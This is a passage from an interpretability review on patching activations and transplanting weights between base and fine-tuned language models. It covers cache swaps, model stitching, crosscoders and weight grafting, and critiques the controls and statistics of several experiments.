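The main results of the cache experiment come from LoRA training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). Loos and Eberle also tested other learning rates for the German task on Qwen2.5, patching all but the last prompt token. With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model answered in German 78–97% of the time at every LoRA learning rate they tested. Patching in the reverse direction gave results that varied much more with the learning rate. With the base model's cache, the fine-tuned model stopped answering in German at learning rates up to 10⁻⁵, but still did so in 64% of answers at 10⁻⁴ and 86% at 2·10⁻⁴.

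Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, followed the same pattern at learning rates about eight times lower. When given the base model's cache, the fine-tuned models still answered in German 60–62% of the time at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 97% of the time at 3·10⁻⁵. At that highest rate, the base model answered in German only 21% of the time when given the fine-tuned cache, although the fine-tuned models almost always did. The behaviour at that rate therefore came mostly from the weights used during generation.

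This resembles the example with two sites. Stronger training may push the model so far towards German that either the altered prompt states or the altered generation weights alone are enough to produce it, and eventually the prompt states may contribute little. A fine-tuned model may therefore rely on a site under one training recipe but not under another that uses the same data. However, with a LoRA learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the fine-tuned cache still produced neither the formal notation nor JSON in the base model.

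### Swapping whole layers

Chaudhury also ran the layer-by-layer patches on Llama-3.2-1B in reverse. Copying tuned activations into the base model had raised the margin between preferred and rejected responses, most strongly around layer 8, but copying base activations into the tuned model changed little. Taken at face value, this puts the site in the table's second row, for sites that are sufficient but that the tuned model does not rely on. Chaudhury interprets the result as evidence that information about alignment flows in one direction, from the tuned middle layers to the base model's output.

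Late-layer patches had little effect in the forward direction, possibly because the two checkpoints scored about the same and the middle-layer patches overshot both. The reverse result strengthens this explanation. If the patches replace the whole residual stream, late base activations should have moved the tuned model to the base model's score, yet its score changed little. If the two checkpoints did score about the same, there was little difference in preference to localise.

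The size of the scores is another reason for caution. At layer 9, patching the full tuned activations gave a mean score of 160.3, and keeping only their four largest principal components gave 161.6. Chaudhury concludes that alignment occupies very few dimensions. But log-probabilities add up over every token of a response, so length can dominate them. If the rejected response is 100 tokens longer and a patch lowers every token's log-probability by 1.6, the margin rises by 160 without any change in preference. Two controls, patching in random noise and patching each base activation back into its own run, had almost no effect. The noise result counts against the length explanation, but it is surprising, because replacing a whole layer's activations with noise should badly disrupt the predictions. Reporting the unpatched scores and a per-token average would help show whether length explains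 the result.

### Repairing a fine-tune with 17 heads

The August 2026 forum post on bad medical advice worked in the reverse direction, patching 17 heads from the clean model into its harmful fine-tune. To choose them, its author divided the Qwen model into 1,008 units, consisting of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers, then searched for a set to patch:

1. Rank all units by how much LoRA training changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
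2. Patch each one alone, and keep those that move multiple-choice medical answers towards safety much more than the typical unit does.
3. Check the survivors on unrelated science questions, to detect general damage.
4. Add units one at a time, keeping each if it improves the medical score without lowering the science score too far.

The author also tried several other ways to repair the model on the same 36 held-out questions.

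| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Patch of 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Removal of one activation direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| System prompt asking for safe answers | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Few-shot prompting, which puts example answers in the prompt, is the most informative baseline. With three examples, and no access to its activations, the model gave safe answers to 23 of the 36 questions. The patch produced 27 safe answers. With so few questions, that difference could easily be chance, but the difference in unsafe answers, 9 against 1, is less likely to be. The fine-tuned model evidently kept the ability to give safe advice, and more than one intervention can bring it out. The patch's success is therefore modest evidence that fine-tuning installed the harmful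 behaviour in these particular heads.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the search first found only five units because its limit on damage, tuned for Qwen, was too strict. After the author tried 13 settings, the search found 14 units, and safe answers rose from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model.

The post claims that the repair works in only one direction, but it does not report patching the 17 harmful heads into the clean model. It lists success with that patch among the results that would change its conclusion. Its evidence for the asymmetry comes from adding a single direction to the clean model. That direction was computed from the average difference between the two models' activations. This intervention is much narrower than patching 17 heads, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the heads are sufficient.

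### Scoring generated answers

The same experiment shows that a multiple-choice score can overstate how much harmful behaviour is transferred. Adding the harmful direction reduced the clean model's margin for safe answers from +25.1 logits to −0.2, while adding a random direction of equal size reduced it only to +19.9. But on 15 questions with written answers, the clean model gave 14 safe answers on its own, 9 with the harmful direction and 12 with the random direction. Only two answers with the harmful direction were unsafe, compared with one with the random direction.

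Written answers bring a different problem, because a patch can change a behaviour by making the text incoherent. In the reverse direction, incoherent text looks like success because it rarely contains the behaviour that the patch should remove. In the forward direction, whether incoherent text looks like success depends on the scoring rule. Loos and Eberle counted an answer as step-by-step reasoning if it contained at least two numbers, so an answer that repeated one number endlessly would count.

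They checked for this in two ways. A language model graded answers on the convention and sycophancy tasks for coherence, meaning fluency and consistency, and the mean score was 97–99 out of 100 across models, directions and levels of coverage. A program also scanned every answer on all 12 tasks for repetition, such as ending with the same short string five or more times in a row.

The scan revealed one serious failure. When the fine-tuned models parsed sentences with the base model's cache at full coverage, 17% of answers from Qwen2.5, 34% from Llama and 41% from Qwen3.5 fell into repetition loops, often of a single label or closing bracket. Parsing accuracy also fell in this condition, partly because generation broke down. Without the scan, the whole drop would look like ordinary reliance on the cache.

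It also helps to report other kinds of failure alongside the main score. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) patched base-model states at the prompt positions of a model that gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. Misalignment fell, and both incoherence and refusal stayed at 0% at every patched layer, so neither can explain the improvement. The rates of these other failures have to cover all answers. Loos and Eberle reasonably exclude refusals and incoherent or off-topic answers when they calculate misalignment, but if a patch caused many such answers, the misalignment rate would be based on a small and perhaps unrepresentative remainder.

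Comparing predictions token by token avoids having to grade text, but the score s can be the same for a patched model that is close to both checkpoints and one that resembles neither. For example, s is 0.5 whether D_B and D_F are both 0.1 or both 5. Loos and Eberle also compute s along an answer that the donor has already written, so it can't show what the patched model would write by itself.

### Why a search needs held-out prompts

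Choosing components by their effect on a set of prompts inflates the effect measured on those prompts. Suppose a search tests 200 components that have no effect, so the measurements are only noise. The best component will appear to have an effect about 2.7 standard errors above zero, but its expected effect on new prompts is zero. Adding components one at a time repeats the problem, because each step favours whichever component happens to suit the search prompts.

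The forum author screened single units fairly strictly, requiring an effect three robust standard deviations above the median. If the effects were normally distributed noise, at least one of 200 units would pass only about a quarter of the time. But the later steps could still have fitted the set of heads to the search questions. The 36 held-out questions test for this, and the test is demanding because it used written answers while the search used multiple-choice ones. Choosing the damage limit for Llama from 13 settings is also a search, so it should be done without using the final test questions.

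The same applies to a sweep over layers. Chaudhury chose layer 8 from 16 candidates and doesn't describe confirming the choice on a separate set of pairs. Choosing from 16 layers leaves less room for chance than choosing from 1,008 units, but a second sample of preference pairs would show whether the peak stays at layer 8.

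## Can the base model read the fine-tuned model's activations?

In the box-tracking experiment, Llama-7B could use activations from its arithmetic fine-tunes, but other pairs of checkpoints may be less compatible. A component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by fixed weights, which measures the stream's size along certain directions. A direct patch works only if the fine-tuned model writes information along roughly the directions that the base model's later components read, and at a similar scale.

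The base model may be able to read the fine-tuned model's activations because the two share starting weights. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that plugging one network's early layers directly into another fails even if the networks differ only in the order of their neurons. A fine-tuned model inherits the base model's order, whereas networks that start from different random weights have no common order. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image models trained from the same pre-trained weights had more similar features and stayed closer together in weight space than models trained from random weights.

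Fine-tuning can still change how activations represent information. If an early layer starts writing a signal in a new direction and later layers adapt to match, the outputs stay the same, so the training loss neither penalizes nor rewards the change. New information is probably the more common problem, because fine-tuning may write it in a direction that the base model's later layers ignore.

### A rotated code

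Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and let s be +1 when the right answer is "cup" and −1 when it is "key". The base model writes (s, 0) on 70% of prompts and (−s, 0) on the other 30%. Its later layers multiply the first coordinate by 4 to get the logit of "cup" minus the logit of "key", so its accuracy is 70%. The fine-tuned model writes (0, s) on every prompt, and its later layers read the second coordinate, so its accuracy is 100%.

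Patching (0, s) into the base model gives a logit difference of 0 on every prompt, so its accuracy falls to chance, 50%. The recovery fraction is then (0.5 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.7), or −0.67, which makes the patch look harmful even though the activation contains the answer on every prompt. Rotating the activation by 90 degrees before inserting it changes (0, s) to (s, 0) and raises the recovery fraction to 1.

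As the rotation grows, the mismatch shows up in the logit difference before it affects accuracy. At 45 degrees, the first coordinate is 0.71s, so the logit difference shrinks from 4 to 2.8, but every answer is still right. Beyond 90 degrees, every answer is wrong.

The two models' activations can also differ in scale. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in the base model. If a patch doubles the length of the whole residual stream, the normalisation before the next component removes the difference. But later base-model components still add outputs of the original size, which now count for about half as much relative to the rest of the stream.

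### Cosines and similarity indices

The simplest check is to run both models on the same text and compare the lengths of their activations and the cosine similarity between them. A cosine near 1 can mislead if the activations share a large constant component. For example, if the base model's activation is (10, s) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, −s), where the task signal s is 1 or −1, the cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, even though the task signal is reversed. Subtracting each model's mean activation before computing the cosine would reveal the reversal.

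Similarity indices compare how two sets of activations vary across many inputs. A common one is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖Cov(φ, σ)‖² / (‖Cov(φ)‖ · ‖Cov(σ)‖)

Here φ and σ are the two models' activations, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA doesn't change under rotation, so two activations that differ only by a rotation score 1, even when a direct patch between them fails. CKA can also be too low. Bansal and colleagues note that adding 1,000 random coordinates to one model's activations reduces it, although later layers could ignore them. CKA is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one model's activations are better than the other's, which is usually the question after fine-tuning.

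*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives these indices some theoretical support by using kernel alignment to bound the error after joining two models through a fitted map. A direct patch uses no such map, so the bound provides little evidence about how well one would work.

### Joining the layers directly

Stitching tests compatibility by running one model's early layers and passing the result to another model's later layers. Without a map between them, this is the same as patching the whole residual stream at every position. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) builds such hybrids from the pre-trained and fine-tuned checkpoints of speech language models, in both directions and at every layer boundary.

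Laubrock built hybrids of Apertus from the base model and a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, taking the first 8 layers from one and the remaining 24 from the other. The score, d′, is 0 when a model cannot distinguish human from AI text and negative when it tends to label them the wrong way round. The base model scored +0.43. The hybrid with base layers below and SFT layers above scored +0.59 (interval 0.41 to 0.80), while the hybrid with SFT layers below and base layers above scored −0.50 (interval −0.74 to −0.25).

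The negative score suggests that the base model's upper layers could read the SFT activations. If they couldn't, a score near 0 would be more likely than a consistent reversal. However, the hybrid did worse than the SFT model, so the base model's upper layers apparently responded to the same activations differently from the SFT model's upper layers. Activations that both checkpoints can read may therefore have different effects in each.

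### Stitching through a learned map

In the rotated example, a quarter turn restored the information. When the right transformation is unknown, researchers can train a simple map, usually linear, while keeping both models' weights fixed. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min over s of L(A₍>ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A)

where r is the output of the sender's early layers, s is the map, A₍>ℓ₎ is the receiver after layer ℓ, and L is the loss. A negative penalty means that the stitched network does better than the receiver did on its own.

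The stitching experiments all used image classifiers. A network's early layers, up to any depth, could be replaced with those of a network trained from different random weights, with little extra error. In one comparison of a supervised and a self-supervised network, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Stitching also showed which representations were better, as when early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. This resembles a successful patch from a fine-tuned model into its base, except that the stitching map had first corrected for any difference in how the two networks encode information.

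A linear map trained on the task can do part of the task itself. Suppose the task is to name the month four months after June. The sender's activation contains the month number and the offset in separate coordinates, (6, 4), but the receiver's later layers need their sum as input. The map can compute 6 + 4 = 10 and write the result where those layers read it. The stitched model then answers correctly even though the sender never computed the sum.

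Real networks show signs of this problem. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image networks could reach high accuracy when a late layer of the sender fed a much earlier layer of the receiver. They suspect the map finds another representation that happens to work, instead of the one the receiver normally gets. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that, with maps trained on the task, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. It attributes this mainly to maps that create activations unlike any the receiver normally gets.

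*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that an adapter with 55,000 weights in one early layer of Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on month questions from 36.3% to 54.3%, which suggests how much a small trained change can do. By comparison, an unrestricted linear map on the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream has about 16.8 million weights. However, adapters after about layer 14 hardly helped.

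Several controls address this. Bansal and colleagues replaced the sender with an untrained network and found a high penalty, especially at later layers, so their map couldn't do the whole task, though it could still have done a small part. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses a closer comparison called self-stitching, which inserts the same kind of trainable map into each original model. If the base model gains as much from a map applied to its own activations as from one applied to the fine-tuned model's, the fine-tuned activations have added nothing.

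Another option is direct matching, which trains the map to minimise the distance between the two sets of activations. This training doesn't use the task's answers, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* found that this avoids the problems above. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict, because it also penalises differences in directions that don't affect later layers. Its method instead trains the map so that the receiver's later internal states match those in its ordinary run.

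For base and fine-tuned models, the text used to train the matching map also matters. A map trained on the task prompts will learn to turn the fine-tuned model's good activations back into the base model's bad ones. Researchers can avoid this by training the map on unrelated text and holding it fixed during the task, but the map may then miss directions that only the task uses.

### The Fourier-plane experiment

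Patching only some directions can test a more specific idea about what fine-tuning improved. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* studied this with Llama-3.1-8B on 1,074 month questions, with offsets of up to 95 months. The base model was always right when the month number and offset added up to 12 or less, but its overall accuracy was 36.3%. A LoRA adapter trained on the correct answers reached 71.9%. Another adapter, whose training target was the shape of an internal representation rather than the answers, reached 73.3%.

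That shape consists of circles, on which a number n can be represented as the angle 2πn/T, where T is the circle's period. With a period of 10, for example, 3 and 13 occupy the same point, so the circle encodes the last digit. At layer 18, the experimenters identified the two-dimensional planes that contain these circles, called Fourier planes. Both kinds of fine-tuning made the circles cleaner, which suggested that cleaner circles caused the improvement.

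The Fourier-plane patch raised the base model's accuracy to only 37.3%. It covered eight planes at the last token, four for the starting month and four for the offset, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Patching a random subspace of the same size raised accuracy about as much.

They then looked for directions without assuming what those directions meant. They subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on every prompt and used singular value decomposition to find the k directions that captured most of the difference. With these directions as the columns of V, the patch was

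h_base ← VVᵀh_ft + (I − VVᵀ)h_base

which takes the fine-tuned values along those k directions and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Directions patched | From the answer-trained model | From the circle-trained model | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 49.2% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 68.9% | 36.5% |
| 64 | 71.3% | 73.0% | 37.2% |
| Donor's own accuracy | 71.9% | 73.3% | – |

With 16 directions, the recovery fractions are 0.82 and 0.88, although the patched model reached 91–94% of its donors' accuracy.

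The 16 directions mainly carried the sum of the month and the offset. When the experimenters replaced each prompt's values along these directions with the average for all prompts with the same sum, accuracy was still 62.9% and 60.5% for the two donors. Averaging over prompts with the same offset instead gave 38.5% and 22.2%. Yet the offset explained more of the variance in the activation difference than the sum did (73% versus 47% for the answer-trained model). The largest differences between checkpoints may therefore not be the ones that improve the answer.

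The failed patch covered planes for the month and the offset, but not for their sum. Its failure is good evidence that cleaner versions of those two inputs at layer 18 were not enough, but cleaner circles for the sum might still have helped.

The successful patch is weaker evidence of compatibility than it may seem, because each adapter changed only one early layer (layer 3 for the answer-trained model and layer 4 for the other). The base and fine-tuned models therefore had identical weights after layer 18, so the base model had all the later components that the fine-tuned model used to read the activations. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, so the base model might lack some of those components.

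A second task in the same paper shows that partial patches can fail even when both models have identical later layers. The model had to break lines of text at a fixed width. The base model's average error was 13.5 characters, and training on the shape of its character-counting representation reduced this to 7.3. The adapters covered only layers 0 to 5, so replacing the base model's full layer-5 state with the fine-tuned model's had to give the same 7.3. Patching only the 16 largest difference directions raised the error to 16.1, and patching 1,024 lowered it only to 9.3. One plausible explanation is that mixing some fine-tuned coordinates with base coordinates creates a state that neither model normally produces.

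### Looking for features that only one checkpoint has

Crosscoders avoid having to assume that both checkpoints use the same directions. They build on sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this to several layers or models at once. With two checkpoints, each feature j has a single activation f_j on a given input but a separate direction in each model:

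h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j^base + b^base

h_ft ≈ Σ f_j d_j^ft + b^ft

In the rotated example, a crosscoder could learn one "cup" feature with direction (1, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model. The cosine between the two directions would be 0, showing that the encoding of "cup" had changed.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty of λ Σ f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^ft‖), which keeps the number of active features small. If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, it looks like something fine-tuning created. Researchers measure this with

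Δ = ½[1 + (‖d^ft‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^ft‖, ‖d^base‖)]

so Δ is 0.5 for a feature with equal lengths in both models and 1 for a feature that only the fine-tuned model seems to have. Lindsey and colleagues called their model comparisons very preliminary and said they did not understand many of the features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, later reported that features exclusive to one model tend to activate often and on unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret.

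Minder and colleagues showed that the penalty can make shared features look new in two ways. In one, complete shrinkage, it removes a feature's base direction because the feature is weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 to the fine-tuned model and 0.4 to the base model. For a contribution of length c, the crosscoder learns the length ℓ that minimises (c − ℓ)² + λℓ. With λ = 0.8, the learned lengths are 0.6 and 0, which give a Δ of 1, while the true lengths give a Δ of 0.8.

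The other artefact is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different features to represent the same concept in each model. A shared feature with length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features that activate on the same inputs, one for each model, also add 2. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, and the separate ones make the concept look new.

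Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by measuring how well an apparently new feature's activations and fine-tuned direction could explain the base model's activations. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. Most of the 3,176 features that a standard crosscoder classified as chat-only failed this test. They also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations per batch instead of penalising the length of feature directions. Its training objective doesn't reward shrinking weak base directions, and two duplicate features take up two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

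The team then tested whether these features mattered by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's later layers. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, the top half reduced the divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50% on the first nine tokens scored, while the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, features with higher Δ did no better than those with lower Δ.

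This shows that the BatchTopK features matter to the chat model, but not that the base model could use them, because the later layers came from the chat model. The dictionary also missed a lot, since over full responses the part of the chat activations that it failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than all its features did. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues try to keep track of old features by taking a dictionary for the model before fine-tuning and fine-tuning the dictionary too.

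### Why failure is harder to interpret than success

A successful patch, with the usual controls, shows that the recipient can use the donor's activation at that site, but a failure doesn't show that the activation lacks the information or that the two checkpoints use different circuits.

Fine-tuning may have changed how the information is encoded, as in the rotated example. If so, mapping the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model's space should restore the effect, even if the map was fitted on unrelated text. If the direct patch fails but the mapped patch succeeds, that is good evidence that the two checkpoints encode the same information along different directions.

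The base model may also lack later components that use the information. This is probably why the formal notation did not transfer through Loos and Eberle's caches. It would also explain the asymmetry that Du and colleagues found, since a post-trained model can keep the components that use inherited information, while the base model has none that use what post-training added. A map fitted on unrelated text should not help, but it might help to also replace some of the later layers with fine-tuned ones. Replacing too many makes recovery uninformative, because the hybrid is then effectively the fine-tuned model.

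Finally, the patch, or the prompt before it, may put the base model in a state unlike any that occurred in its training. Chat templates are an obvious risk, and the forum post *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* reports that Gemma 2's official template often breaks the base model. Yet much of the chat behaviour seems to occur at the template tokens. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of chat-only features activate mainly on them. A patch at those tokens could therefore fail because of the format alone. Loos and Eberle largely avoided this problem because their recipients were already chat models. With a true base model, one can use plain user and assistant labels in both checkpoints, as the replication did, but this risks missing features that activate only on the official template.

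## Does a successful patch show which weights fine-tuning changed?

Subtracting one checkpoint from the other shows exactly which weights changed. After full fine-tuning, almost all of them usually have, and many of the changes may have nothing to do with the behaviour researchers want to explain. A successful activation patch finds a place where the improvement is visible in the activations, but the weights that store the improvement may be many layers earlier, so the patch doesn't show which changes produced the behaviour.

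### Two components in a row

Suppose component A multiplies its input by a gain a, and component B multiplies A's output by a gain b. For an input of 1, the model's output is ab. Both gains are 1 in the base model, so its output is 1. The output rises to 2 if fine-tuning doubles only a, and to 4 if it doubles both gains.

We can patch a component's activation, as in CMAP, or transplant its weights. A transplant copies the component's fine-tuned weights into the base model, and the component then computes its output from the base model's own activations. For each intervention, the table shows the resulting output and the share of the gap between the checkpoints that it closes.

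| Change to the base model | Fine-tuning doubled only a | Fine-tuning doubled a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A's activation | 2 (all) | 2 (one third) |
| Patch B's activation | 2 (all) | 4 (all) |
| Transplant A's weights | 2 (all) | 2 (one third) |
| Transplant B's weights | 1 (none) | 2 (one third) |
| Transplant both | 2 (all) | 4 (all) |

Patching B's activation always recovers the whole change, even when B's weights are the same in both checkpoints. Transplanting B's weights shows whether they changed, because it recovers nothing when only a has doubled.

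In the month-arithmetic experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, patching at layer 18 recovered most of the improvement, but transplanting that layer's weights would have done nothing, because the answer-trained adapter had changed only layer 3. The corresponding test in the box-tracking experiment would be to copy the weights of Goat-7B's Value Fetcher heads into Llama-7B. If accuracy stayed at 0.66, those weight changes would not be enough on their own to improve it.

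Research on editing facts supports the same conclusion. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to find where a model stores a fact. The tracing results were uncorrelated with how well an edit to a layer's MLP weights inserted a new fact. However, editing is a looser test than transplanting because an editing method computes new weights for whichever layer it targets, so success shows only that the layer can hold the fact. A transplant uses only the changes that fine-tuning made.

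When both gains double, the change in output has three parts:

(a + Δa)(b + Δb) − ab = bΔa + aΔb + ΔaΔb = 1 + 1 + 1

Transplanting A's fine-tuned weights into the base model recovers one third of the improvement, and transplanting B's recovers another third. The remaining third is an interaction that appears only when both components have their new weights. In the reverse test, putting A's base weights into the fine-tuned model lowers the output from 4 to 2, which removes two thirds of the improvement. A therefore accounts for one third or two thirds of the improvement, depending on which checkpoint receives the transplant. If we score the logarithm of the output instead, the interaction disappears and each component contributes half in either direction.

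For the same reason, a transplant doesn't perfectly separate a component's own change from the change it inherits through its input. When both gains have doubled, B's new weights add 1 to the output if B receives its input from the base model, but 2 if it receives the fine-tuned model's input, which is twice as large.

### Searching for a small set of weights

Transplants can be as small as individual weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call the result a grafted model:

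θ_graft = γ ⊙ θ_ft + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base

θ stands for all the weights, ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication, and γ is a mask with a 1 for each weight taken from the fine-tuned model and a 0 for each weight taken from the base model. The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 text classification tasks, then used gradient descent to learn a mask for each task that kept the grafted model's errors low.

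Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, were enough to keep roughly 95% or more of the fine-tuned accuracy. On a sentiment task, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned model 92.3%. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%. If the base model was guessing on the second task, at 50%, the graft closed 91% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models.

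The size of a weight's change was a poor guide to its importance. Grafting the weights that had moved the most worked much less well than grafting a learned set of the same size, at least when the sets were small. But learning which changes to keep is itself a kind of training, since gradient descent selects them to do the task well. Its success shows that a small sufficient set exists, but the fine-tuned model may not depend mainly on that set. Panigrahi and colleagues found good sparse grafts after training with stochastic gradient descent, but after training with AdamW, which is more common for language models, they found them only if they had also penalised the total movement of the weights.

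### Weight patching for instruction following

*Weight Patching* transplants the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron at a time. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B, and copies these weights:

- For a head, it copies the query weights, which determine what the head looks for, and the output weights, which determine what it writes to the residual stream. It leaves out the key and value weights because several heads share them in the newer models. In the 3B model, for example, 24 heads share 8 sets.
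- For a neuron, it copies the two sets of incoming weights that determine how strongly the neuron activates (gate and up) and the outgoing weights that determine what it writes (down).

The tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or entirely in capital letters. Answers to these prompts are long, so no single token shows whether the model has processed the instruction. The experimenters scored an internal state instead. They ran the instruction-tuned model with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in the residual stream at a fixed token position, which gave a direction v at each layer. They chose the layer where adding v to the base model best restored the behaviour, which was layer 17 of 28 in the 3B model.

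The score F is the similarity between v and the residual stream at that layer and position. The exact effect of component c is

E_w(c) = average over x of [F(base with c's fine-tuned weights, x) − F(base, x)] / G(x)

where G(x) is the gap in F between the fine-tuned and base models on input x. An effect of 1 means that c's new weights alone bring the base model's score up to the fine-tuned model's.

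Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model. A first-order approximation took 6 and 28 seconds:

Attr(c) = average over x of [Σ Δθ_p · ∂F/∂θ_p] / G(x)

The sum covers the weights p in component c. Each term multiplies the change that fine-tuning made to a weight by the gradient, the rate at which the base model's score changes with that weight.

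The approximation leaves out interactions between weights, even within one neuron. A neuron's contribution depends roughly on the product of its gate, up and down weights. If all three double and we ignore the activation function, the contribution rises from 1 to 8, an increase of 7, but the approximation predicts an increase of 3. In practice, the exact and approximate rankings shared 66–68% of their top 20 heads. For the top 1,000 neurons, the overlap was 80% in the 3B model, 53% in the 8B model and 49% in the 13B model.

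On the capital-letters task, activation patching ranked middle-layer heads and nearby neurons highest, whereas weight patching gave high ranks to neurons in early layers. When the experimenters transplanted the weights of the top-ranked components in groups, the early neurons recovered much more of the behaviour than the heads that ranked highly under activation patching. We would expect this if the neurons' weights store much of the change and the heads pass on the resulting signal. The title-writing task gave similar results in all three models.

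The transplant could understate the heads' role, though. Activation patching carries over the effect of all of a head's weights, but the transplant did not include the key and value weights. If fine-tuning had improved the value weights, the heads would seem only to pass on improvements made elsewhere, even though they stored part of the improvement.

The experimenters also looked for links between the two sets of components. For each of the top 20 heads under activation patching, they found the 200 earlier neurons whose weight changes had the strongest estimated effect on the input the head depends on. On average, 34–37% of these neurons also ranked among the top neurons under weight patching, with 54–57% for the best-matching head. By comparison, two random sets of 200 neurons from the 3B model would share about 0.1%. However, both rankings come from multiplying the same weight changes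 by gradients of closely related scores, so some agreement is built in.

### What one direction can miss

Scoring by a single direction makes the search practical but limits what it can find. Only six IFEval tasks gave a direction that reliably restored the behaviour, and *Weight Patching* leaves out the rest. The method may therefore work best on behaviours with a simple internal signal. Even for those behaviours, fine-tuning could have created a second route that doesn't use v, and components on that route would score close to zero.

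A component can also raise the score without strengthening the signal. Suppose the similarity is a cosine, v points along the first coordinate, and the base state is (3, 4). The score is 3/5. A transplant that sets the second coordinate to zero gives (3, 0) and raises the score to 1, although the signal is still 3. The change might improve the behaviour by removing interference, but it might also destroy information that the answer needs.

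For components after the chosen layer, *Weight Patching* instead measures how close the patched model's next-token predictions are to the fine-tuned model's. It also measures IFEval accuracy after transplanting groups of components. Transplanting the top 5% of heads and neurons restored much of the instruction following, and the sets chosen by weight patching consistently did better than those chosen by activation patching. These behavioural tests are stronger evidence than the similarity score alone.

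Scoring components one at a time can also miss interactions between them. In the fine-tuned 3B model, ablating a fairly small group of early neurons made performance on the capital-letters task collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

### Changing weights at particular tokens

A component may matter at one token and not at another. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, test this by changing the model's weights as it reads a prompt:

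1. Before each token, load the fine-tuned weights for the chosen components and the base weights for all the others.
2. Process the token, and keep its keys and values in the cache.
3. Choose the weights again for the next token, which can read everything in the cache regardless of which weights produced it.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B on facts about which actors appeared together in films. The main dataset had 1,000 invented films with real actors, each described in several short articles and question-and-answer pairs. A typical test prompt was "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

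In the simplest experiments, Nief and colleagues switched all the weights at the chosen tokens. Using fine-tuned weights at the first actor's name and the last token gave nearly the full fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. Using them at every other token instead gave accuracy near zero, about the same as the base model's. They conclude that the fine-tuned models use two pathways, an "enrichment" pathway that adds information about the co-star while the model processes the first actor's name, and a "recall" pathway that retrieves the co-star at the last token.

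Each pathway was sometimes enough on its own, but this varied between models. Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. When every token except the last used fine-tuned weights, accuracy was near zero in all models except GPT-2 XL, where it was much higher. Nief and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 XL can also extract the co-star at tokens between the name and the end of the prompt.

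The two parts of the graft test different things. The prompt begins with the actor's name, so using fine-tuned weights there produces essentially the same keys and values as running the fine-tuned model, and is equivalent to patching part of the cache, as Loos and Eberle did. At the last token, the fine-tuned weights operate on a context that the base model processed. If this succeeds, the changed weights must be able to retrieve the co-star from the base model's representation of the name. An activation patch at the last token could not show this, because it would also import whatever the fine-tuned model had already extracted from the enriched name.

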